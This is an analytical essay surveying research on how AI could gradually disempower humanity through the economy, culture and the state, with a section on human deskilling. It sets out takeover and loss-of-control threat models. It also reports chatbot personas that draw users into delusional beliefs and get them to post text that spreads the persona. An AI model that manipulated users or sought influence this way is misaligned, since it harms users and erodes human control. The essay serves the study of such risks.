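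Critch and Krueger define economic displacement as most people having no power "to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". They think an economy in which machines did most of the trading would be bleak, but not yet a threat to survival. The threat comes if automated corporations also take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and can supply one another with raw materials. If these corporations could then sustain themselves and grow without people, humanity "would lose its trade leverage for influencing their activities". Dockworkers similarly lose the leverage of a strike when cranes can unload ships without them. Critch and Krueger credit the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control, but the passage they quote is about machines that can outthink people and does not mention trade.

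People's loss of leverage explains why a machine economy might not protect them, but not why it would harm them. Critch and Krueger explain the harm with what they call the human fragility argument. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore be fatal to humans, so a technology that changes the planet unstoppably will probably kill us unless somebody makes sure it doesn't. They compare expecting to survive such changes to picking a planet at random and expecting to be able to live there.

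This seems too pessimistic for an economy that grows out of the present one. Its buildings, laws and farms already suit people, and pollution would have to build up for a long time before the air became unbreathable. The argument is more convincing about the long run, once a machine economy is large enough for its side effects to change the climate or the atmosphere. Critch and Krueger concede that nobody can say how much risk a particular safety effort would remove.

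Enfeeblement is a separate entry in their list. If machines did most of the work, people might become physically or mentally weaker and mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. To catch this early, Critch and Krueger suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills. Against displacement, they call for ways to keep people, and AI systems that share human interests, economically relevant. The two remedies address different problems, because a population could do well on all of those tests and still have nothing to sell to the machine economy.

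### Damage that builds up until something breaks

Kasirzadeh begins by observing that people who worry about extinction have usually treated it as a separate subject from the "ethical" or "social" risks of AI, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and misinformation. She cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that his fears were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because social harms that are not existential individually could together produce an existential catastrophe.

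She contrasts the decisive hypothesis, illustrated by the paperclip maximiser, with an accumulative one. The philosopher Toby Ord takes the decisive view when he describes existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment in history. Under the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions wear down society over a long period "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". She distinguishes the two hypotheses using three features of complex systems.

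| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Small causes with large effects** | One superintelligent AI sets off a rapid cascade | Local harms compound until they pass a threshold |
| **Connections** | Every major infrastructure is within the AI's reach | Only some critical systems depend on AI, and the effects spread from them |
| **Feedback loops** | Each gain helps the AI pursue its own goals | AI, the economy, politics and society affect one another in many directions |

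On the accumulative hypothesis, society loses its ability to absorb shocks, which Kasirzadeh calls systemic resilience. Imagine a country that can withstand a shock of size 10, and suppose each year's harm from AI reduces this by 1. After two years it can withstand 8, so a blackout of size 4 does little lasting damage. After seven years it can withstand only 3, and the same blackout brings it down. The account therefore needs a triggering event. Until one comes, a country that can withstand a shock of 3 may look much like one that can withstand 10.

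Harm in one area makes harm in other areas harder to contain. Surveillance makes people censor themselves and trust public institutions less. People who distrust institutions are less likely to believe an official who denies a false rumour, and if the rumour is about a bank, it can damage the economy. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis doesn't require any of the AI systems involved to be superintelligent.

### The "perfect storm" scenario

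Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Her January 2024 version is set in 2035, when AI runs much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

By then, hardly anyone can distinguish fabricated video from real video, and propagandists tailor messages to individuals to sway elections and stir up unrest. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and later link the devices into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments, including democracies, adopt mass surveillance in the name of national security, so people become afraid to speak freely, and trust in the media and institutions collapses in several countries. Financial firms use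 AI to design products so complex that investors can't tell them from safer ones, while trading algorithms make markets more volatile.

These harms become catastrophic when an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents leaves billions of people without electricity. Already unstable markets crash, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. AI systems that had made only minor errors fail more seriously in the turmoil, and the failures spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, regional conflicts grow into wars, and recovery may become impossible.

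The blackout leads to collapse because of the earlier harms. If markets had been stable and the public had believed official announcements, the same blackout might have caused only a recession and an inquiry. The attack on the grids is also a result of accumulated harm, as the culmination of security failures that began with household devices.

Much of the damage starts with people who mean to cause it, including fraudsters, propagandists and attackers, so Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class much of it as malicious use. Competition plays little part in the scenario. The scenario adds an account of how these abuses could make one another worse.

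Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisation. She replies that none of those civilisations was as interconnected as the present one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She regards the complexity as a strength, because it is closer to how AI affects society, and proposes computer simulations to develop the hypothesis further. Without them, the scenario shows how a collapse could happen but gives little idea of how likely it is.

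She also thinks the two kinds of catastrophe call for different institutions. Superintelligence might require centralised control and something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A network of local and regional bodies, modelled on environmental protection agencies, would be better suited to accumulating harms, with each body monitoring the effects of AI in its own area. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses her distinction to argue that a model of AI catastrophe by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne should allow for more ways a catastrophe could happen.

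### What each account shared with the 2025 argument

By 2023, Critch and Russell had published much of the economic half of the 2025 argument. They described a gradual handover, driven by competition, that nobody had planned and that benefited almost everyone at first. They also said companies would stop protecting people they no longer needed as workers or customers. This is the economic version of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without them.

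Critch and Russell did not extend the reasoning to governments or culture. In their story, the state is too slow and poorly informed to rein in the companies, but it still depends on its citizens. They also do not suggest that machines might shape people's beliefs so that they no longer want to resist. Their catastrophe is physical and ends with people short of water and air. Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda was even narrower, because it deliberately left out futures in which humanity survives but does not flourish. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, argue that permanently losing the power to direct the economy would be an enormous loss even if nobody became poorer.

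Kasirzadeh's account is broader than the production web. It covers economics, politics and public trust, and harm in one area worsens harm in the others, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. But she doesn't explain why these systems served people, so she gives no reason to expect them to stop doing so when machines do the work. In her scenario, people are still useful when they lose their safety, and eventually perhaps their civilisation.

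Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list accumulative risk and the gradual transfer of power to well-behaved AI as two separate dangers. They say the hypotheses on their list rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject another. That seems right for these two. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario ruins companies and governments along with everyone else, and stronger power grids and calmer markets would help prevent it. In the world Kulveit and colleagues fear, the grid might never fail and the markets might be booming, and making them more resilient would not give people back their influence.

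## The 2025 view: economies, cultures and states serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the influence people have over their institutions comes from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and songs and stories need people to repeat them. All of these therefore have to suit people to some extent, even when nobody is directing them.

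### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. People live within large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their future in turn. These systems are fairly well aligned, in that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
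3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both of these will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially together, people will probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme, they could not even keep themselves alive.

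The third claim is conditional, so the argument does not depend on AI being able to do everything by a particular date. This weakens one criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and the 2025 paper as two versions of one hypothesis, and objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. It calls models that ignore how society shapes technology unrealistically simple. That is a fair warning to anyone predicting when disempowerment will happen. If progress stalled when machines could do half of all jobs, institutions would still need people for the other half, and the third claim would be just as true but would apply only in part.

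Unlike the third claim, the fourth could hold even if institutions needed as many people as ever. Suppose a lender earns most of its profit from late fees. Its staff could look for the customers most likely to miss a payment and offer them larger loans, but their time is limited and some would feel bad about it. Software could search every account overnight. Customers would then be worse off even if the lender dismissed no one. Someone who doubts that institutions serve people because they need them could still accept the fourth claim. On its own, though, it implies only worse versions of familiar abuses, which voters could still regulate. The case for a permanent loss of influence depends on the third and fifth claims.

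The first claim drew objections from people who thought it too generous. A reader of Kulveit and colleagues' announcement argued that people have benefited from modern institutions even though these were always poorly aligned, and that power was moving from people to bureaucracies and corporations long before AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, also treats the present alignment of institutions as a premise of the whole argument. One of the co-authors seems to agree in part, and said while restating the argument for a sceptic that institutions are aligned with people "way less than they seem". That remark is compatible with the first claim if "aligned" in the claim refers to results. A company with no commitment to people can still produce much of what they want because it cannot make money any other way. Its good results would then be a poor guide to what it would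 do once it had another way to make money.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example of an economy giving people what they want. People like coffee and will pay for it, so farmers, shippers and cafés supply it. People can also use explicit control, which means steering a system on purpose, by paying extra for beans from a farm that treats its workers well, joining a boycott or voting for a law on farm wages.

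Much of what the coffee trade does for people happens without anyone steering it. A coffee company needs people to pick, drive, roast and serve, so it has to pay them enough to turn up, and they spend their pay on coffee and everything else. The trade feeds its workers because it needs them, though nobody designed it for that purpose. This is implicit alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues say is hard to notice because "we have never seen its absence".

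If machines did all the picking, driving, roasting and serving, nobody could strike, and a law on farm wages would achieve nothing. Customers could still boycott the company, but those who had lost their wages would have little money to withhold. Explicit control therefore depends partly on implicit alignment, which is why the third claim is that both would weaken when institutions stop relying on people.

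Dependence on people also limits what an organisation can do to others. In the comments under Kulveit and colleagues' announcement, a reader suggested that the paper had overlooked the harm bureaucracies already do. A co-author replied that bureaucracies can take only actions that human minds can think of and human staff are willing to carry out. An official told to evict a family can delay, lose the file or resign. This protection doesn't depend on wages or customers, and it disappears once software carries out the instruction.

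Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst regimes ran on human effort, which left people some influence and made the regimes liable to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. They don't claim that being needed has ever kept people safe, and they mention seized property, revoked rights and genocide. History supports only a weak form of their argument. The Soviet famine of the early 1930s and the Chinese famine that began in 1959 each killed millions of people, and both governments lasted for decades afterwards. A state can evidently let many of its people starve if enough survive to farm, fight and administer, so its need for people protects the population as a whole much better than it protects any individual.

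### The economy

People matter to the economy as both workers and customers, and the two roles support each other. In the United States, labour receives 60 per cent of income and consumers buy 70 per cent of output. Labour income pays for much of that consumption, so companies have to make things that working people want.

An economy without wages need not collapse for lack of buyers, because companies and governments buy things too. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which households buy 70, while companies and the government buy 30. After automation it produces 1,000. Households live on dividends, state benefits and the few remaining wages, and buy 120. Companies and the government buy the other 880, mostly chips, robots, power stations and the materials to build more of them. Households can buy 71 per cent more than before, but their share of sales has fallen from 70 per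 cent to 12 per cent. Investors therefore direct land, steel and engineers mainly towards what companies and the government buy, and housing and restaurants become a minor part of the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues write that, without unprecedented redistribution, a falling labour share means a structural decline in what households can consume. A reader of their announcement pointed out that this need not follow. The argument still holds if spending guided by human preferences shrinks only as a share of all spending. In that case, households could have more to spend but less influence over what the economy does.

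Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a condition in which people may live better than their grandparents while control of nearly all the world's resources passes to others. Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer secure what they need to live, which could happen while incomes are still rising. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 30 of it on food, housing and heating. Its income then doubles to 200, but companies bid up the price of land and energy for their data centres, which raises the cost of the same necessities to 240. The household could buy more films and computers than before, but it could no longer afford the food, housing and heating it needs.

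Another reader doubted that things would go that far, and estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 per cent of present world output, and a smaller share as the economy grew. Anyone willing to pay could then keep people alive cheaply, although in this scenario no company has a commercial reason to. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, doubts that such goodwill would last. In an August 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he imagined that the resources one person uses could instead simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then look irresponsible. This is the most speculative step in the account, because it assumes that whoever decides would believe the simulated beings matter.

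Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that would drive the change:

- **Competitive pressure.** Companies that keep decisions in human hands lose business to faster and cheaper rivals.
- **Scalability asymmetries.** Training a second expert takes as long as training the first, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power.
- **Governance gaps.** Companies can adopt AI faster than regulators can respond.
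- **Anticipatory disinvestment.** People and companies who expect machines to take over stop investing in human skills.

Competition is a familiar reason to replace workers with AI, but scalability would be a reason even for a company with no rivals. Suppose an insurer pays 50,000 to train each claims assessor, while an AI assessor costs 5 million to develop and 100 for each copy. For 50 assessors, training people costs 2.5 million and the AI costs just over 5 million, so the insurer trains people. For 1,000 assessors, people cost 50 million and the AI costs 5.1 million. The largest organisations would therefore switch first, and an agreement among competitors to keep human staff would be expensive for all of them even if nobody cheated.

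Early evidence on jobs is consistent with the argument but shows much less than it predicts. Later in 2025, one of the co-authors began *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a collection of warning signs. It includes a finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment fell among young people in jobs where AI is better suited to replacing workers than to helping them. They checked other explanations, including remote work and changes that began during the pandemic, but did not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. Even if it was, a young person who fails to become a programmer may find other work. The thesis concerns a world with no other work to find, and only a lasting fall in labour's share of income would be a sign of that.

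### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean the beliefs, customs and values that people pick up from one another, as well as the arts. They treat these as variants that compete and spread, much as Hendrycks had treated AI systems in his paper on natural selection. A proverb that is easy to remember, for example, outlasts one that isn't. Until recently, every variant depended on people to invent it, like it enough to keep it, and teach it to others.

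An ideology that ruins its believers will eventually run short of them, which limits how harmful ideologies can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. They lasted more than two centuries by recruiting converts, so the limit works slowly, and it does not protect people whom an ideology's followers persecute. Still, it is one reason why most surviving customs are ones people can live with.

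Machines can now write text, choose which text people see and teach it to other machines. Suppose a harmful creed loses 20 per cent of its believers every year, because it damages their health or they grow disillusioned, and the remaining believers recruit enough people to replace half of those lost. The creed shrinks by 10 per cent a year, and after 20 years it has 12 per cent of its original following. Now suppose the creed stays just as harmful, but chatbots that have picked it up bring in another 15 recruits a year for every 100 believers. It grows by 5 per cent a year, and after 20 years it has more than two and a half times its original following.

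Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily. Sydney was the name used by the Microsoft chatbot that alarmed its users in February 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, and that text became available for training later models. A model that has learned enough about Sydney can play the character, although Microsoft never intended to pass it on.

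The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* describes a stronger case. In March 2025, the co-authors wrote that selection would eventually favour AI personas that seek influence. By the autumn, the co-author who compiled the roundup thought this had happened. Some chatbot personas had been drawing users into delusional beliefs and getting them to post material on Reddit that could evoke the same persona in other people's chatbots. Later models may also learn the persona from those posts, so the roundup recommends removing them from training data. These personas still need human hosts to do the posting, so they are some way short of a culture that could continue without people. If they harmed their users badly enough, the old limit would apply to them too.

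More ordinary attachments may be more important, because they give people reasons to defend what machines produce. The roundup also covers an MIT study of the Reddit forum "My Boyfriend is AI", which has 27,000 members. Most of the relationships began by accident, about a tenth of them while the person was using AI for work. A quarter of the members reported benefits such as less loneliness, some reported dependency, and many grieved when a company updated the model. The forum's members are unlikely to be typical users, but when OpenAI planned to retire some models, users who felt attached to them publicly argued against it.

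In the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, the danger to beliefs came mainly from people deliberately using chatbots to influence others. In the 2025 argument, the danger can arise without a propagandist. Relative disempowerment in culture would mean that people still read, sang and argued, perhaps with more pleasure than ever, but that most of what circulated came from machines and reflected what machines reproduce well. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people could no longer rely on culture to keep them safe. Beliefs that harmed their holders could spread unchecked, and a population might stop seeing its own survival as worth defending. The loss would be hard to measure, since the people affected might sincerely say they had what they wanted, and there is no figure comparable to wages for who shapes a society's beliefs.

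### The state

Citizens steer a state explicitly when they vote, protest or go to court. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states must also take account of their citizens because they rely on them for tax revenue, security forces and the legal system.

A government funded mainly by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on wages, and is considering a repressive law that would make a tenth of its workers emigrate. The law would cost it 8 a year. If it instead raised 90 from AI companies and 10 from wages, the same law would cost it 1. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a state funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. They made a similar argument in *The Economist* in 2025. Countries funded mainly by oil revenue are a partial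 test of this argument.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup failed within days. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that AI could let a tyrant rule without willing functionaries. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any state that automates its forces, including democracies. A democracy might do so to save soldiers' lives, but its next government would inherit forces that cannot refuse orders.

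People write laws, argue about them in court and sit on juries, so laws have to be ones that people can understand and will enforce. If AI drafted the regulations, advised the parties and decided the cases, the law could become too long and change too quickly for any citizen or legislator to follow. Citizens would keep their legal rights but would have to rely on AI to find out what they were.

Replacing human officials with AI might make a state serve people better. In 2025, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, the government had built it with Microsoft on top of OpenAI's models, and citizens had been using it since January as a chatbot for online public services. The government hopes that Diella will gradually take over public procurement and so reduce corruption. A state's dependence on people therefore protects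 citizens from some abuses but exposes them to others, such as officials taking bribes to award contracts. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about the net effect once machines have replaced nearly everyone, which a single procurement system can't test.

One of the co-authors gave readers of the announcement a more concrete example. A government installs an AI slightly more capable than people. Some want its founding instructions to favour world peace and others want them to favour the national interest, so the instructions end up muddled. Rival factions keep editing them. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, and everybody else is permanently marginalised. No one in the story intends that outcome, although somebody has won. Whether nobody or a small group would then control such a state is a separate dispute.

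Relative disempowerment in the state would leave elections, courts and generous public services in place, but officials would rarely overrule the software that drafted their decisions, and voters would choose between parties whose policies neither they nor the parties fully understood. Duvenaud expects people to fight hard over what remained. In the 80,000 Hours interview he suggests that if people's only income were a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, they could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their own group more. Many citizens would feel forced to become full-time activists, but they would still have nothing to offer the state in return. Absolute disempowerment would follow if the state stopped paying people, or stopped protecting them from harm, and nobody could make it resume.

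### What the paper owes to earlier work

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge several earlier accounts. They say that one of Critch and Russell's types of risk matches theirs, and they describe their work as generalising studies of single systems. For the economy, they cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 2018 about what AI might do to employment and the distribution of income. For culture, they cite Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, who in 2023 described a "machine culture" in which AI takes part in creating, transmitting and selecting ideas. On this account, the 2025 paper adds the claim that the economy, culture and the state depend on people in the same way and could stop depending on them together. Krueger, one of the co-authors, had also helped to write the 2020 passage about humanity losing its trade leverage, which anticipated the economic part of the argument.

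The paper covers other predecessors more unevenly. Its introduction says that discussion of AI risk focuses largely on deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned AI. For misuse it cites Slattery and colleagues' repository, which also has entries on competitive dynamics and the loss of human agency. The reference list includes Hendrycks's paper on natural selection but omits the 2023 overview, which makes the gap in the literature look wider than it was. One reader of the announcement asked whether the authors had seen Hendrycks's arguments, which the reader said "sort of" looked like gradual disempowerment.

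Another reader corrected the paper's claim that *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. One of the essay's two scenarios ends in a sudden loss of control, although the essay rejects the picture of an AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the other scenario, which Christiano calls going out with a whimper, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes the 2025 paper as an expansion of that scenario. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another forum post, describes one version of the threat as similar to Christiano's, perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI. Christiano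 didn't explain why institutions had served people before, so the paper's second claim does not come from his essay.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper as the first formal treatment of a view he had long tried to express. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if AI becomes superintelligent and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. His outlook is more pessimistic than the paper's, as he thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long after being disempowered.

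The ICML version is only eleven pages long and has a blunter title. The original subtitle was *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, while the new title states that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. "Position" at the front marks it as a paper that argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. Kulveit and colleagues also reworded the abstract to say that AI may "amplify existing misalignments", which makes it clearer that the fourth claim is about faults institutions already have. The steps of the argument are the same, and the lay summary on the conference's website repeats the original executive summary.

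The ICML abstract, the executive summary and the six claims use the word "disempowerment", never "enfeeblement". The sixth claim defines disempowerment by what people can command and influence and doesn't mention what they know or can do, so a population could be disempowered in this sense with all its skills intact.

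## Is the danger losing skills or no longer being needed?

The 2023 overview describes enfeeblement as people losing skills, while Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing their position. Either can happen without the other.

### A translator and a pilot

| | **Others need the person's work** | **Others do not need it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill kept** | An electrician wiring a new data centre | A translator whose customers switch to cheaper software |
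| **Skill lost** | A pilot who can't land by hand but must by law be aboard | A bookkeeper whose firm automated its accounts ten years ago |

A worker can be disempowered without being enfeebled. Suppose a translator handles 2,000 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $200. Software then produces translations that her customers find good enough, for 1 cent a word. To match that price, she would have to work for $20 a day. She still translates as well as she did the week before, and a training course would not help her.

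Suppose an airline pilot has relied on the autopilot for so long that he can no longer land by hand. The law still requires a pilot on every flight, so the airline has to pay him, and a pilots' strike would ground its planes. He is enfeebled but not disempowered. A few weeks in a simulator might restore his skill. But if parliament repealed the law and the autopilot was good enough to replace him, flying well would not restore his bargaining power.

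Losing a skill and no longer being needed tend to lead to each other. A translator who is no longer needed finds other work, stops translating, and is rusty after ten years. A pilot who has lost the skill of flying by hand still has legal protection, because a person is supposed to be able to take over when the automation fails. Once airlines can show that pilots can't do this, they have a good argument for flying without them. The two losses would have to be prevented in different ways, since the translator needs an income that lets her keep practising and the pilot needs hours at the controls.

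The difference also affects whether a whole society could recover. People in the translator's situation would still know how to run things but would have little to bargain with. People in the pilot's situation might keep all their current legal powers and be unable to use them. If nobody could run the power grid without AI, for example, voting to switch the AI off would cause a blackout. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment permanent, which is easier to believe of a society that has lost its skills as well as its position.

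### Skills that people stop acquiring in advance

Kulveit and colleagues connect losing skills with no longer being needed through an incentive they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people and firms invest in AI instead of in skills they expect machines to take over, the shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI "more likely and necessary".

Suppose a firm spends 40,000 to train a junior analyst, who then brings in 10,000 a year more than she costs, so the firm needs four years to get its money back. If its managers expect software to do her job in three years, they stop hiring juniors before the software exists. Three years later the software arrives and is mediocre. By then some of the senior analysts have retired and nobody has learned to replace them, so the firm buys the software anyway.

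The prospect of AI taking over a job is less likely to deter students than firms from paying for training, because firms also risk losing trained employees to competitors. Suppose a degree costs 60,000 and adds 10,000 a year to a student's pay for 20 years. It brings in 200,000, or only 50,000 if AI takes over the job after five years. Ignoring interest, the student should still enrol unless she is more than 93 per cent sure that AI will take over that soon.

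Advice to stop training people can be badly wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals kept training them, and almost a decade later many still could not find enough. The episode also suggests a limit to skill loss. When a skill becomes scarce, pay for it rises, which draws more people into training. That correction works only if somebody is left to teach and the training doesn't take so long that employers give up waiting.

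The 2023 overview describes people losing interest in learning once machines do the work. Anticipatory disinvestment depends only on what people expect machines to do, so it could begin earlier and damage skills that no machine yet has. In this account, people lose skills because they expect to lose their position, and losing those skills then hastens the loss of position. But Kulveit and colleagues give the idea one paragraph and cite no evidence for it.

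The closest thing to evidence is a study of young workers that one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors had included among his warning signs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for problems that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

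In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to cover data up to June. On a simpler, descriptive measure, the employment gap for young workers had widened from about 15 per cent to 19 per cent in a year, mainly because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more. Employment across the whole workforce showed no such pattern. The researchers caution that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that some national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

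When firms keep their experienced staff but stop hiring beginners, the pattern fits anticipatory disinvestment, but it also fits ordinary replacement, in which AI has already taken over the beginners' tasks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying occupations that managers expect AI to take over but in which it still performs badly. If firms had stopped hiring beginners there too, expectations would be the more likely cause.

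Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a US government household survey and found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but still showed no significant increase. This doesn't contradict the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey, while the payroll data would show one fewer programmer. The fall in programmers matters more for the question of skills, because the graduate won't learn to program in the shop.

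### Krook's benevolent guardian

Some writers who accepted the 2025 thesis still thought the danger was that people would lose their own abilities. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI much cleverer than any person that acts in humanity's best interests. People who make their own decisions do worse than those who ask the AI, so more and more people ask it. Their ability to decide, think critically and care for one another then wastes away from disuse. Krook says this is not an alignment problem, because the AI does nothing its users would object to.

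Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of an adult's money and life choices. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father held that control from 2008 to 2021. As he points out, she kept touring the world and giving complicated performances throughout. She lost her authority but kept her skills, which makes her more like the translator than the pilot. The same is true of his other main example, in which a self-driving car refuses to take its owner, who may be a good driver, to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet.

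In Krook's argument, lost skill matters later, when a person tries to regain control. Spears could ask a judge to let her run her own life again, and she was visibly able to. Someone who had not made a serious decision for 13 years would have a weaker case, and the guardian could cite that lack of practice as a reason to stay in charge.

Krook starts by assuming that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. Many readers won't accept this, since people already let fund managers run their pensions, and Krook himself cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. His account of how skills disappear doesn't depend on that assumption. Sometimes workers stop practising a skill because a machine does that part of the job, and sometimes the jobs disappear, leaving people nowhere to learn it. For the second case, in which the loss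 of jobs comes first, he cites Kunst's study of more than 160 countries, which found that technology had cut the number of craft jobs in manufacturing, and with them the chance to learn craft skills.

### Doctors, puzzles and programmers

Colonoscopy provides a fairly direct test of deskilling. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for growths that might become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study in its search that directly tested whether clinicians got worse without the software after working with it. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they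 did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures they performed without the software.

Budzyń and colleagues did not run a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reported a longer trial in Norway with a different result. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table gives the percentage of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

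| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to improve and stay improved. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better afterwards than before. The study found no measurable loss or gain of skill among the doctors.

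The Norwegian trial weakens the Polish finding but does not refute it. Its results for experienced doctors are uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and may have readjusted. All 32 doctors in the two studies were still doing colonoscopies, so any who had lost skill were, like the pilot, still needed.

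The evidence is more consistent for people who are still learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers gave people three rounds of logic puzzles and offered simulated AI help only in the second. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the last round, when they had no help. Participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

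*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This did not hold for users on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those whose habits had shifted furthest towards AI use tended to do better without it. The researchers think such contests select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it.

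If this pattern holds generally, AI could make a small group more skilled and most people less skilled. That would be milder than the outcome in the 2023 overview, where eventually nobody understands the systems that keep everyone alive. A few thousand experts could keep a power grid running, but they couldn't give millions of voters the understanding to check what the experts or their machines were doing.

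### Keeping the job but not the judgement

Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, another co-author of the 2025 paper, have since helped Anthropic look for disempowerment in real conversations with its chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is deskilled but no less powerful.

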